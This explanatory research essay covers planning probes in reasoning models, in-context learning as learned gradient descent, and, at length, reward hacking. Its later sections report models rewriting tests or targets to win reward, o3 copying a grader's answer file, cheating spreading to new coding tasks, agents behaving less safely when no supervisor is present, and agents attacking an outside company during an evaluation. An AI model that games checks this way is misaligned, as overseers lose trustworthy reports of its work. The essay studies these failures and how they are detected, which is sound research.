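These results fit amplification well, though they don't prove it. If a grandmaster chose one in every 25 of a club player's moves, the club player would still choose the other 24, but we'd credit the grandmaster with much of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues point out that a borrowed token can redirect everything after it.

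*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that training makes the model more reliable at small sub-tasks it can already sometimes solve, and that the model can then combine these into solutions the base model didn't produce. For example, if a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each right half the time, it will complete all 20 about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model will complete all 20 about 12% of the time.

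Much of the dispute is about whether a base model can already solve a problem if it produces the solution once in a million attempts. For predicting what the model can do in practice, that should not count as being able to solve it. The case that training amplifies existing behaviour is stronger for checking and backtracking, since base models already do both.

A written plan may also fail to guide the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests for this by cutting the reasoning off at earlier and earlier points and checking how the model's predicted answer changes. If the prediction stays the same with most of the reasoning removed, the missing text had little influence. According to the paper, rewarding correct answers doesn't ensure that the reasoning influences the answer.

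### How far ahead a reasoning model plans

If a model worked out its whole argument before writing it, the written steps would describe a latent plan. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such plans in Qwen3-32B and in a smaller Qwen model they had trained on 12 types of task. They trained probes to predict the final answer from the activations at each token of the reasoning.

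In one task, the model has to determine whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. An approximate count doesn't help, because one more occurrence changes the answer. The probes' accuracy stayed near chance (50%) until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%.

In another task, which requires graph search, the model gets a shuffled list of one-way links that form either one large loop or two smaller ones, and has to decide whether a path connects two points. Suppose the links are A→B, B→C, C→A, D→E, E→F and F→D, and the question is whether A leads to E. The links from A lead to B, then C, then back to A, so the answer is no. Each step depends on where the last one ended. The probes could detect the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

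The models probably hadn't computed the answer in advance. A failed probe is usually weak evidence of this, but the same method easily recovered the answer at the end, and without written reasoning the models did little better than guess on both tasks. On easier questions, the probes did find an early signal, which Xu and colleagues interpret as a rough impression based on familiar patterns.

The usual training objective may partly explain this short horizon. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, note that models learn to predict one token at a time, and that training always supplies the correct earlier tokens. A model therefore never has to continue from a poor choice of its own during this training. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning, where a model does continue from its own output, might create more pressure to plan.

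Noci and colleagues trained models to look ahead instead. In a small Sudoku, for example, either 1 or 3 might fit in the first empty cell, but only 3 fits in a later cell in the same row, so the first must be 1. Before filling a cell, their model runs several extra steps in its activations, and it is trained to predict one of the coming tokens at each step. They compared it with an ordinary model and with one that had the same number of extra steps but no training to predict ahead.

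| Task | Ordinary training | Extra steps only | Trained to look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

On the larger Sudoku, extra computation made no difference without the new objective, so the limit came at least partly from the original training objective. The maze results improved much less, and even the model trained to look ahead failed on nearly four in five mazes.

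## Recognising a learning algorithm that training has produced

A network can get better at a task while someone is using it, even though its weights no longer change. If a language model reads ten film reviews, each labelled "zig" or "zag", it can often label the eleventh correctly. This is called in-context learning, and it could work in two ways. The model may learn the meaning of the labels from the examples, or the examples may only indicate which familiar task to do, in this case sorting reviews into good and bad. Both explanations fit the result with ordinary reviews, but they predict different answers when the labels follow a rule the model did not encounter in training.

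### Agents that kept learning with frozen weights

In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), a DeepMind team led by Jane Wang used reinforcement learning to train recurrent networks on families of tasks. One family was the bandit problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among slot machines whose payout rates are unknown and new in every episode. At each step, the network received its last choice and the reward that followed. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) describes the same arrangement for a later agent.

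Suppose one of two slot machines pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and their positions are random. A network that always picks the left machine will win half the time on average. A network that tries both and stays with the better one will win closer to 70%, so training favours networks that keep track of their rewards. When researchers froze the weights after training, the network still explored new machines and settled on good ones, using its activations to keep a record of the episode. This is called meta-reinforcement learning, because a slow learning process that changes the weights produces a faster one that runs in the activations.

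The fast process can be well adapted to the length of an episode. The standard benchmark for bandits is the Gittins index, a rule that is optimal when the choices continue forever and later rewards count for less. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* points out that a trained agent can beat this rule in short episodes by exploring less.

In 2018, Wang's team proposed that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, learns in a similar way, and that dopamine drives the slow process.

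### The dispute over what the agents showed

In 2020, members of an online AI alignment forum argued over whether these agents were evidence that learning algorithms emerge spontaneously. One machine-learning researcher objected that people should have expected the result, because the best strategy for a bandit problem uses past rewards and reinforcement learning often finds near-optimal strategies. He accepted the term "learning algorithm", but he thought "conditioning on observations" described the result equally well and saw no reason for anyone to change their views because of it.

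He also objected that the experiments measured only behaviour. Whether a network searches depends on its internal computation, so performing well on bandit tasks is almost no evidence either way. If "search" covers anything that adapts quickly, every generally capable agent is a mesa-optimiser by definition and no experiment can be informative.

His opponent replied that Hubinger and colleagues had called this line of work the closest machine learning had come to producing mesa-optimisers. He found it hard to imagine a similar agent finding its way out of new mazes without something like a search. If the brain also works this way, he argued, a capable general learner has already produced a second learner inside itself, which makes it more likely that future AI systems will too.

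The opponent also cited an experiment designed to show whether such an agent uses a model of its environment. In a simplified version, there are two doors. The left door usually leads to room A and the right door to room B. The agent takes the left door, ends up in B by an unlikely accident, and finds a reward there. If it simply repeats rewarded choices, it will take the left door again, but if it uses a model of the doors, it will switch to the right one. The evidence favoured a model, but a fixed rule such as "after a reward in the unlikely room, change doors" would lead to the same choices.

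The two sides agreed on what the agents did. The objection about behaviour seems right. To identify the procedure behind the choices, researchers needed a learning algorithm simple enough to recognise in a network's weights.

### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Gradient descent on a linear model is simple enough. The model predicts y as w·x, where x and w can be single numbers or lists, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The loss, summed over the examples, is

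L(w) = ½ Σ (w·x − y)²

and its gradient is Σ (w·x − y)x. At w = 0 this is −Σ yx, so one step of size η gives

w = η Σ yx

The prediction for a new input, the query, is then

w·query = η Σ y(x·query)

Linear attention, a simplified form of attention, can compute the same prediction. In attention, each example supplies a key and a value. Linear attention multiplies each value by the dot product of its key with the query and adds up the results. If the key is x and the value is ηy, the sum is exactly the prediction above.

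For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), with η = 0.1 and a query of 3, the attention layer computes 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. One step of gradient descent moves w from 0 to 1, which also gives a prediction of 3, half the correct answer of 6.

The layer never stores w as a separate number. An investigator therefore can't use the earlier test for an optimiser that improves a single candidate, which would mean editing the fitted line and seeing whether the network corrects it. It is also doubtful whether a layer that takes one step and stops counts as an optimiser under the 2019 definition, since it doesn't compare candidates.

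### The same procedure on larger numbers

Each further step multiplies the error in w by 1 − η Σx². For the pairs above, Σx² is 5, so the error halves each time and w approaches 2. If we double the inputs and the targets, the right answer is still w = 2, but Σx² becomes 20 and the multiplier becomes 1 − 2 = −1.

| Steps taken | w for (1, 2) and (2, 4) | w for (2, 4) and (4, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
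| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 0 |

On the doubled pairs, w alternates between 4 and 0 forever. If we triple the original numbers instead, the multiplier is −3.5, and w goes to 9, then −22.5, and keeps growing in magnitude.

The number of examples matters too. Four copies of each original pair also bring Σx² to 20, so w would swing in the same way even though every number is familiar. Training can set η to suit the usual number of examples, but linear attention cannot reduce η when there are more.

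A learned procedure can therefore be a real learning algorithm that works for any slope and still fail outside its training distribution, because training tuned its step size to inputs of a certain size and number. Testing it only on new slopes would not reveal this failure.

### What trained networks contained

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) set the weights of a linear attention layer by hand so that the layer performed one step of gradient descent. They then trained such a layer from scratch to see whether training would produce the same weights. Each training task had ten examples of a new random linear rule, with ten numbers per input, so no task was repeated.

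Training produced very nearly the same weights as the hand-made layer's. When the team corrected for scale and averaged the two sets of weights, the resulting layer did equally well. On 10,000 new tasks, the trained layer's predictions closely matched those of gradient descent, and changed with the query in closely matching ways. When the team enlarged the inputs beyond the training range, the trained layer's error rose along with gradient descent's. This is better evidence that the layer had learned gradient descent than its accurate predictions are, because many procedures can fit a line to ordinary inputs.

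Networks with several layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps. Gradient descent matched them only with a second operation added, which shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. Suppose Σx² is 5 in one direction and 0.5 in another. With a step size η of 0.1, the error halves at every step in the first direction but falls by only 5% in the second, and a much larger η would make the error in the first direction diverge. Multiplying the inputs by 1 − 0.1 × Σx² changes the two sums to 1.25 and about 0.45, which allows a larger η without divergence in either direction.

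With this change, a five-layer network and the modified procedure made almost identical predictions, but averaging the two sets of weights now made performance worse. The evidence that the network ran this particular procedure is therefore weaker than for a single layer.

These experiments trained the networks directly on regression problems, with each input and its target packed into one token. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) instead trained networks to predict the next item in a sequence, which is closer to how language models learn. Each item was a list of numbers generated from the previous item by a hidden rule. In the simplest case, the rule was a random rotation with some noise. Every sequence had a new rule, so a network couldn't succeed by storing a single rule in its weights.

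| Network | Tasks | What the researchers constructed | What they found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of linear attention | regression; simple sequences | weights for one gradient step | nearly the same weights |
| Several layers of linear attention | regression; simple sequences | gradient steps combined with rescaling of the inputs | closely matching performance |
| Standard seven-layer transformer | simple sequences, partly hidden ones and non-linear ones | a procedure to compare with the later layers | copying in the early layers, then similar errors and probe results |

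In the standard transformers, the first layer copied each item next to the one that followed it, which turned the sequence into training pairs. Later layers then behaved as if they were fitting a linear model to those pairs. As the sequence grew longer, the errors of three-layer and seven-layer networks fell almost exactly as the errors of three and seven steps of the constructed procedure did. The team had tuned that procedure to perform well, not to imitate the networks, which makes the match more convincing. But two different procedures can have the same error, and the other evidence for these larger networks comes mostly from probes.

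Von Oswald and colleagues found that, when items are long lists of numbers, they could replace any attention layer after the first with a linear one and hardly change the results. This is good evidence that, on these tasks, the network doesn't find the most similar earlier item and copy what came after it, because picking out a single best match requires strongly non-linear attention. Copying would also work badly on these tasks, since close matches become rare as the lists get longer. Fitting a linear model doesn't have this problem.

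They also gave the trained networks ordinary regression problems, as alternating inputs and targets. The networks had not been trained on such lists, but they improved with more examples. They still did worse than they should have because they paired every item with the next one. From the list 1, 2, 2, 4, such a network gets the correct pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), but also a false pair, (2, 2), made of the first target and the second input. The best fit to all three has a slope of 14/9, or about 1.56, instead of 2. Placing a trained separator between the examples greatly reduced the error. As with the doubled inputs, we could predict this mistake only by knowing the procedure.

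### From regressions to language models

The researchers acknowledged limits to their results in both studies. In their 2022 paper, they wrote that it would be unreasonable to attribute the abilities of large models to gradient descent on linear models, and that gradient descent may be one of many ways to learn in context. In their 2023 paper, they noted that their sequences consist of continuous numbers and lack the deep hierarchical structure of language.

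In-context learning also differs from ordinary training of the same model. In training, the change to an early layer depends on an error measured at the output. When a model reads a prompt, its early layers process the examples before the later layers have computed anything, so it can't reproduce what gradient descent would do to all its own weights, though it could fit a small model inside its activations.

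*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general result that applies to standard attention. It proves that the effect of a prompt on a transformer block is equivalent to a change in the weights of the layer after attention. Suppose that layer multiplies its input by 3, and the examples in the prompt raise its input from 2 to 3. The output then rises from 6 to 9. Without the examples, changing the weight from 3 to 4.5 would also give 9. In a real block, the smallest such change is a simple one called a rank-1 update, and it is different for each query.

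The equivalence holds for any prompt and any weights, including random ones, so even an untrained network that can't learn from examples satisfies it. The network also never computes the changed weights. The result therefore doesn't prove that every language model learns by gradient descent. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that any series of weight changes can be written as gradient descent on some loss. It therefore matters whether that loss measures how well the model does the task. They prove that it does for linear attention with suitable weights, where they recover the single regression step derived above.

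*Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) shows that a linear attention layer can also take a gradient step when the task is classification rather than regression. Each example counts towards its own class, with a weight equal to its similarity to the query. Standard attention uses a function called softmax, which gives close examples much more weight and divides each weight by the total.

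Suppose one example of class A has a similarity of 0.9 to the query, and two examples of class B each have 0.5. Under linear attention, B wins by 1.0 to 0.9. If each example's vote is instead e^(5 × similarity), A gets 90 and B gets 24, and dividing by the total gives A 79% of the vote. Copying every example four times would not change these shares, so softmax attention avoids the problem that extra examples caused for linear attention. Dragutinović and colleagues describe the division as a step size that adapts to the context, and their trained one-layer networks used both it and the exponential weighting.

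Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, prove that a softmax transformer can take one rescaled gradient step per layer. They also prove that training can find such a layer, and that applying it repeatedly works on data from outside the training distribution, under certain conditions. However, they train the layer to imitate a gradient step, so their result doesn't show that training a transformer to predict text would produce such a layer.

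The evidence for learned gradient descent is very strong for single linear layers, fairly good for small transformers on artificial sequences, and weak for large language models.

### Memorising tasks or generalising

Most of these networks encountered new rules throughout training. A language model encounters some tasks repeatedly, so it could also store the common ones and use the examples to pick between them. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied when a transformer does this and when it uses a more general strategy. They trained networks on a fixed number of tasks drawn at random from a wider range, and compared them with two ideal strategies. The memorising strategy assumes that the current task is one of the training tasks, while the generalising strategy assumes that it could be any task in the wider range.

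In one of the three settings, the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. Suppose, for example, that training used only two urns, with 80% and 20% red balls, and the network now sees 60 red and 40 blue balls from a new urn. The memorising strategy assigns almost all the probability to the 80% urn, and so predicts red with a probability of 0.80. The generalising strategy adds one to each count and predicts 61/102, or 0.60. After only 6 red and 4 blue balls, the memorising strategy would have predicted 0.76, so its prediction becomes less accurate with more evidence.

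To see which strategy a network follows, Wurgaft and colleagues measured where its predictions fell between those of the two strategies. In this example, a prediction of 0.65 would be a quarter of the way from the generalising prediction to the memorising one. The networks mostly memorised when there were few training tasks and generalised when there were many. For numbers in between, they generalised first and memorised later.

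The explanation is a trade-off between fit and simplicity, like the one behind the description-length formula. The memorising strategy is more accurate on the training tasks, but it has to store all of them. Wurgaft and colleagues give the log odds that a network memorises as

γ × N^(1−α) × (loss advantage of memorising) − (complexity penalty for memorising)

where N is the number of training steps. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data for each strategy with standard software. The constants γ and α, and a third one inside the penalty, came from fitting the formula to the networks' predictions. Early in training, the penalty dominates and the network generalises. Later, the loss advantage has had time to build up, and the network switches.

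The formula explained 97% of the variation in the networks' outputs in linear regression, agreed with them at a rate of 0.92 in classification, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with them in the urn setting. It also predicted the networks' position between the two strategies, with correlations of 0.98 or 0.99. These figures are averages over many combinations of network width, task size and prompt length. The formula also did well on training conditions that the team hadn't used to fit it.

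The account allows for only two strategies. Together they explain nearly all the behaviour in these settings, but they may not do so elsewhere. Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted and tested the account only on sequences from the training tasks. They leave new tasks, where the choice of strategy matters most, for later work.

### When the ability fades

A network that can learn new tasks in context may lose that ability with more training, even as its performance on the training tasks keeps improving. According to the formula, the time until this happens grows faster than linearly with the number of training tasks. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the ratio of the complexity penalty to the loss advantage would quadruple the time. With enough tasks, the two strategies make nearly the same predictions on the training data, so the loss advantage almost vanishes and the network might never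 switch.

The measured times grew in this way, although the last two switches came later than predicted. Widening the layers made the network memorise more, which fits the idea that complexity is penalised less in larger networks. So a larger model that has trained for longer on the same tasks isn't necessarily a better learner.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes networks trained on a task that they could solve either from their weights or from the context. The networks eventually settled on a mixture of the two strategies. The strategies also helped each other. In-context learning could emerge temporarily because of what it shared with the strategy that later replaced it. Wurgaft and colleagues treat their two strategies as separate competitors, so their formula may not account for this kind of help.

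### Tests that separate recognition from learning

An investigator with a finished model usually doesn't know which tasks it was trained on, but can change the examples it is given and see what happens to its answers.

| Change to the examples | Expected if the model recognises a known task | Expected if it learns the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two labels throughout | it keeps to the usual labels | it follows the swapped labels |
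| Use a rule unlike any in training | it settles on a familiar rule | it approaches the new rule |
| Add more examples of the new rule | it may become surer of the wrong rule | its error keeps falling |
| Change a single target | its answer rarely changes | its answer shifts, most for similar queries |

Swapping labels is the easiest test, but a model could pass it if it had already learned in training to give the opposite answer. Success on a rule that the investigator has just generated at random is stronger evidence that the model learned the rule from the examples in its prompt, because it is less likely to have seen that rule in training.

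Changing a single target gives the most exact prediction. If we raise the second target from 4 to 5 in the earlier pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), one gradient step with η = 0.1 should now predict 3.6 instead of 3 for a query of 3. A network limited to the slopes 1, 2 and 3 would still find that 2 fits best, and would output 6 both times. If the network's output shifts by the predicted amount for many different changes, it probably runs something close to the proposed procedure.

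Researchers can also test for recognition inside a model. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B prompts whose examples all showed the same relation. For example, a prompt might pair France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo, then ask about Italy. They also made corrupted prompts with inconsistent examples, which lowered the model's accuracy. They then copied part of the activations from a consistent prompt into a corrupted one, a technique called activation patching.

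Copying about 70 of the 4,096 dimensions at one point in the model restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying all the others restored none. When the team copied in activations for a different relation, the model's answers tended to follow that relation instead, a change like answering "Italian" instead of "Rome". Copying random sets of the same number of dimensions had little effect. The model therefore seems to represent which task it is doing in a small set of dimensions, and to use that information when it answers.

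This is what we'd expect from task recognition, since a model that already knows the capital of Italy needs the examples only to identify the question as one about capitals. The result doesn't rule out learning from the examples in other prompts. If the examples paired invented words with random colours, the model would have to carry the pairs forward to the answer, because a record of the task would not be enough. Patching the activations for one pair should then change the answer to a question about that word without changing answers about the other words.

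## Catching strategies that exploit the reward

Most of the failures described so far appeared when a network received inputs unlike its training data. Reward hacking, in which a network earns reward without doing what the designers wanted the reward to measure, can happen during training itself. For example, if a program gives full marks to code that passes three tests, a model can earn them by writing code that recognises those tests and returns the expected outputs.

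Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare the reward used in training with a true reward that scores what the designers want. The training reward is unhackable if increasing it can never decrease the true reward. They prove that training rewards are almost never unhackable. If the system can adopt any strategy, including random mixtures, the training reward is unhackable only when one of the two rewards is constant. An investigator should therefore assume that an exploit exists and ask whether training has found it.

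### How an exploit spreads

Training reinforces an exploit, like any other strategy, only if it appears among the sampled attempts and scores above their average. In an idealised version of training, each round multiplies a strategy's share of the attempts by its reward and divides by the average reward. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, derive this rule for a method that refits the model to its own attempts, weighted by reward. They assume that rewards are positive and that the model can represent any set of probabilities.

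Suppose a model uses an exploit in 1% of its attempts, and the exploit always earns a reward of 1. An honest attempt solves the task 30% of the time, so it earns 0.3 on average. The odds of the exploit start at 1 to 99, and each round of training multiplies them by the ratio of the average rewards, 1/0.3, or about 3.33.

| Round | Odds of the exploit | Share of attempts | Average reward | Tasks solved |
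|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 1.0% | 0.31 | 29.7% |
| 1 | 0.034 | 3.3% | 0.32 | 29.0% |
| 2 | 0.112 | 10.1% | 0.37 | 27.0% |
| 3 | 0.374 | 27.2% | 0.49 | 21.8% |
| 4 | 1.247 | 55.5% | 0.69 | 13.4% |
| 5 | 4.157 | 80.6% | 0.86 | 5.8% |

After four rounds, more than half of all attempts use the exploit. The average reward has more than doubled, but the number of tasks solved has fallen by more than half.

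A model can learn to exploit faulty scoring without detecting the fault. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that keeping the high-scoring outputs can be enough to make a rare error common.

An exploit spreads more slowly when honest attempts receive higher rewards. If honest attempts received 0.9 on average, the odds of the exploit would grow by only 11% per round, and it would take 44 rounds to make up more than half of all attempts. So we should expect exploits to spread fastest on tasks that are hard for the model.

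### What real training changes

Most reinforcement learning of language models uses policy gradients, which adjust the weights in small steps. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a simple model that chooses among fixed strategies. Each strategy has an adjustable number that determines how often the model chooses it, and training changes that number at a rate of

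share of attempts × (reward − average reward)

In the example above, this rate is 0.01 × (1 − 0.307), or about 0.007, when the exploit has a 1% share. At a 50% share it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.65) = 0.175, which is 25 times as high. A rare exploit therefore spreads slowly at first. Starting at 0.1% instead of 1% would add two rounds to the time it takes to reach half of all attempts under the idealised rule, but would make that time about nine times as long under this one. Because an exploit can stay rare for so long, a long period without visible cheating is weak evidence that none will appear.

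The two rules also differ when an exploit and an honest strategy both earn the maximum. The idealised rule leaves their ratio unchanged. Under policy gradients, whichever of the two was more common at the start increases its lead, as long as some other strategy earns less.

Real networks also use the same weights for every task, so a reward on one prompt can change the answers to others. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied this effect in a tiny transformer that multiplies single digits. For each of 64 problems, the checking program accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer.

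Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. After training, the share was 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer and 16% when all 64 problems shared one, though the 16% is an average over ten seeds with results from 2% to 56%. The difference was larger with GRPO, a method widely used on language models that compares each answer with others sampled for the same prompt. With GRPO, the share fell by 10 percentage points when each problem had its own wrong answer and rose by 66 when they all shared one.

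The number of problems sharing a wrong answer matters because training makes the answer more likely on problems where it is accepted and less likely where it is rejected, and shared weights spread both effects to the other problems. When the team gave each problem its own copy of the network, that number no longer mattered.

Studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning amplifies exploits or only inherits them from the model it starts with. Li and colleagues suggest that training amplifies exploits that work on almost every task, such as editing a test file, but not those that work on a single task. This may help settle the dispute, but they haven't tested it on full-sized language models, and in their small model the direction of the effect sometimes depended on the step size.

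Their result also affects which faults to fix first. They compared two repairs to the checking program that removed equal numbers of wrongly accepted answers. Removing the shared wrong answer led to accuracy 8 points higher than removing the separate ones at the normal step size, and 38 points higher at a larger one.

### Three early cases

OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* describes an agent trained in 2016 to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could score without finishing the race. As DeepMind (2020) explains, the points for targets made going in circles the best strategy. A better training algorithm would have reached the same result more reliably.

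The second case is CycleGAN, a pair of networks trained without reinforcement learning. They convert images from one style to another and back, for example from an aerial photograph to a street map and then to a photograph again. Training penalised any difference between the first photograph and the last. In 2017, Chu and colleagues found that the first network was encoding details of the photograph in the map, as a pattern too faint for people to see. The second network used the pattern to restore features, such as objects on roofs, that the map didn't show.

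In 2019, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The simulator let an agent move a box while standing on it, and the seekers learned to ride boxes over the hiders' walls. The reward correctly measured who was hiding successfully, but the physics allowed a move the designers hadn't intended.

### How exploits get into the pool of attempts

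Language models are trained on text that describes many ways to cheat, so they can use some exploits from the start. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 32 sets of real regulations as simulations, leaving out the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They trained a model to score well under these rules, without asking it to look for loopholes. Whenever the model found one, they closed it, so the model had to look for others.

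Reinforcement learning rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes. Three search methods that made the same number of attempts without changing the weights found 43% to 54%, so ordinary sampling could probably have found most of the loopholes that training found. The model may have read about some of the historical loopholes, which makes these results weaker evidence that it could find new ones.

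Training data can also introduce an exploit. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked models to combine a list of numbers arithmetically to reach a target. The model writes its expression in one Python file, and a second file tests it. Because the model can edit both files, it can also earn the reward by changing the target or making the test always pass. The team used the test result as the reward and checked the arithmetic separately, so they could identify every exploit.

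When they applied reinforcement learning directly to eight open models, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at the puzzle. They then repeated the experiment with a common preliminary step, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to write the solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. In about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, o4-mini had cheated.

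After this step, the models still almost never cheated. But within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, several that had resisted before began to cheat, and one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, eventually cheated in 96% of its attempts. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, stayed near zero, so a few bad demonstrations don't always have this effect.

The demonstrations also seem to have influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without demonstrations, always changed the target instead.

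Removing the bad demonstrations beforehand kept cheating near zero and gave the highest solve rate on the puzzle, about 78%. Warning the model in its prompt not to edit the tests also suppressed cheating, but with the stricter of two warnings the model solved no puzzles. Measuring only the cheating rate would have missed this failure.

### Spread to other tasks

Khalifa and colleagues then gave the trained models ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark. They used a language model to count how many of the solutions that passed the visible tests did so by cheating, for example by returning the expected values directly. The rate rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The language model's judgements agreed only moderately to substantially with those of human reviewers, so the exact rates are uncertain,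 but the increases are large.

Models that had been rewarded for tampering with files in the puzzle copied answers from the tests in HumanEval. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had acquired a general tendency to exploit rewards. However, both tasks involve code and tests, so the result is evidence that one form of cheating spread to another, but not that it spread to other kinds of misconduct.

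There is some evidence that reward hacking can spread beyond the tasks where a model learned it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a study by Taylor and colleagues (2025), who trained models on many examples of low-stakes reward hacking. The models went on to exploit rewards in new settings, and some also behaved harmfully in unrelated ways. Most of the training examples were deliberate demonstrations of hacking, so the study is weaker evidence about the effect of a few accidental ones.

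### Exploits by models that use tools

Thaman's benchmark tests whether models exploit a task when they could complete it honestly. Thirteen models from 2024 and 2025 had access to files and a command line for tasks such as finding the relevant entries in a large server log. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file containing the grader's precomputed answers and copied them. This took two steps, compared with about eight for the honest method.

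Each task also had a harder version, which required more honest work but offered the same opportunities to cheat.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero started from the same base model, but DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. The gap between their exploit rates fits the idea that reinforcement learning makes exploits more common, but it doesn't compare one model before and after reinforcement learning. Thaman points out that the rest of their post-training also differed. Reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to a high exploit rate, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also trained partly with it and didn't have one.

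Exploit rates rose on the harder tasks for all 13 models. Based on the odds calculation, this may be because an exploit has a larger advantage when honest work earns less reward. The models weren't training on these tasks, though, so the calculation can only explain habits they had already acquired. Cheating also rose sharply at the fifth step of a job, the first step the model couldn't check for itself.

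Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit, for example by removing unnecessary access to files and enforcing stricter checks. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. This resembles a conflict test for a shortcut. If the models had depended on exploits for much of their success, removing the opportunities would have lowered the success rate.

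METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that a group of agents had attacked an outside company during a security evaluation, mainly, it seems, to find out how the scorer worked.

### What the training record can't show

A developer may be unable to detect reward hacking from the training record alone, because the reward can rise whether the model's work gets better or worse. Suppose the checking program accepts 50% of a model's answers at first and 60% later, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%. The share of all answers that are both accepted and correct then falls from 45% to 42%, even though the reward has risen.

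Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that more detailed records don't solve the problem. The training run would produce the same prompts, answers and verdicts whether all the accepted answers were right or some were wrong, so a monitor limited to that record can't tell these cases apart. The proof assumes that the monitor has no other information about which answers are correct. A reader who can do the arithmetic has such information, and a second, better test provides it. Three common checks each supply some of it.

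### Hidden tests

Hidden tests, which the model can't see or change, will usually expose code that only returns the answers to the visible tests. But Khalifa and colleagues warn that an ordinary mistake can also cause code to pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, so someone still has to look at the failures.

Hidden tests also miss exploits that produce the right output. When o3 copied the grader's answers, its output was correct, so the benchmark recorded a success. The exploit was visible only in the log of which files o3 had opened. If developers make hidden tests part of the reward, training will favour whatever passes those too.

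### Comparing the score with independent judgements

Developers can have people, or a more reliable program, judge a sample of attempts throughout training. If the reward rises while the judged quality doesn't, the model may be exploiting the reward.

Sampling only from rewarded attempts makes exploits easier to find. At the start of the worked example, exploits make up 1% of all attempts but 3.3% of those that earn a reward. A random sample of 100 attempts has a 63% chance of including at least one exploit, compared with 96% for a sample of 100 rewarded attempts. This only helps if the judge recognises the exploit, and a judge that makes the same mistake as the reward will approve it.

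Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, compared a visible score with a hidden score for safe behaviour in small text-based games. In one game, a short route to the goal runs through a hazard. The hidden score always penalises this route, but the visible score does so only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28 points on the visible score and 13 on the hidden one. The gap between the scores widened when the team trained smaller models directly on the visible scores.

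A good hidden score can also be an accident. In another game, which tests whether an agent will let itself be switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got close to the highest possible hidden score. But its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile that switches it off for an object to collect.

### Reading what the model did

Çağatan and Zhao discovered this by reading trajectories, the step-by-step records of what an agent did and wrote. Trajectories can reveal an exploit behind a correct answer, but they can also make a poor strategy look like an exploit. In a text version of the boat race, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single scoring tile, much like the boat that circled in 2016. This earned it only 9 visible points, while a model that completed laps earned 24.

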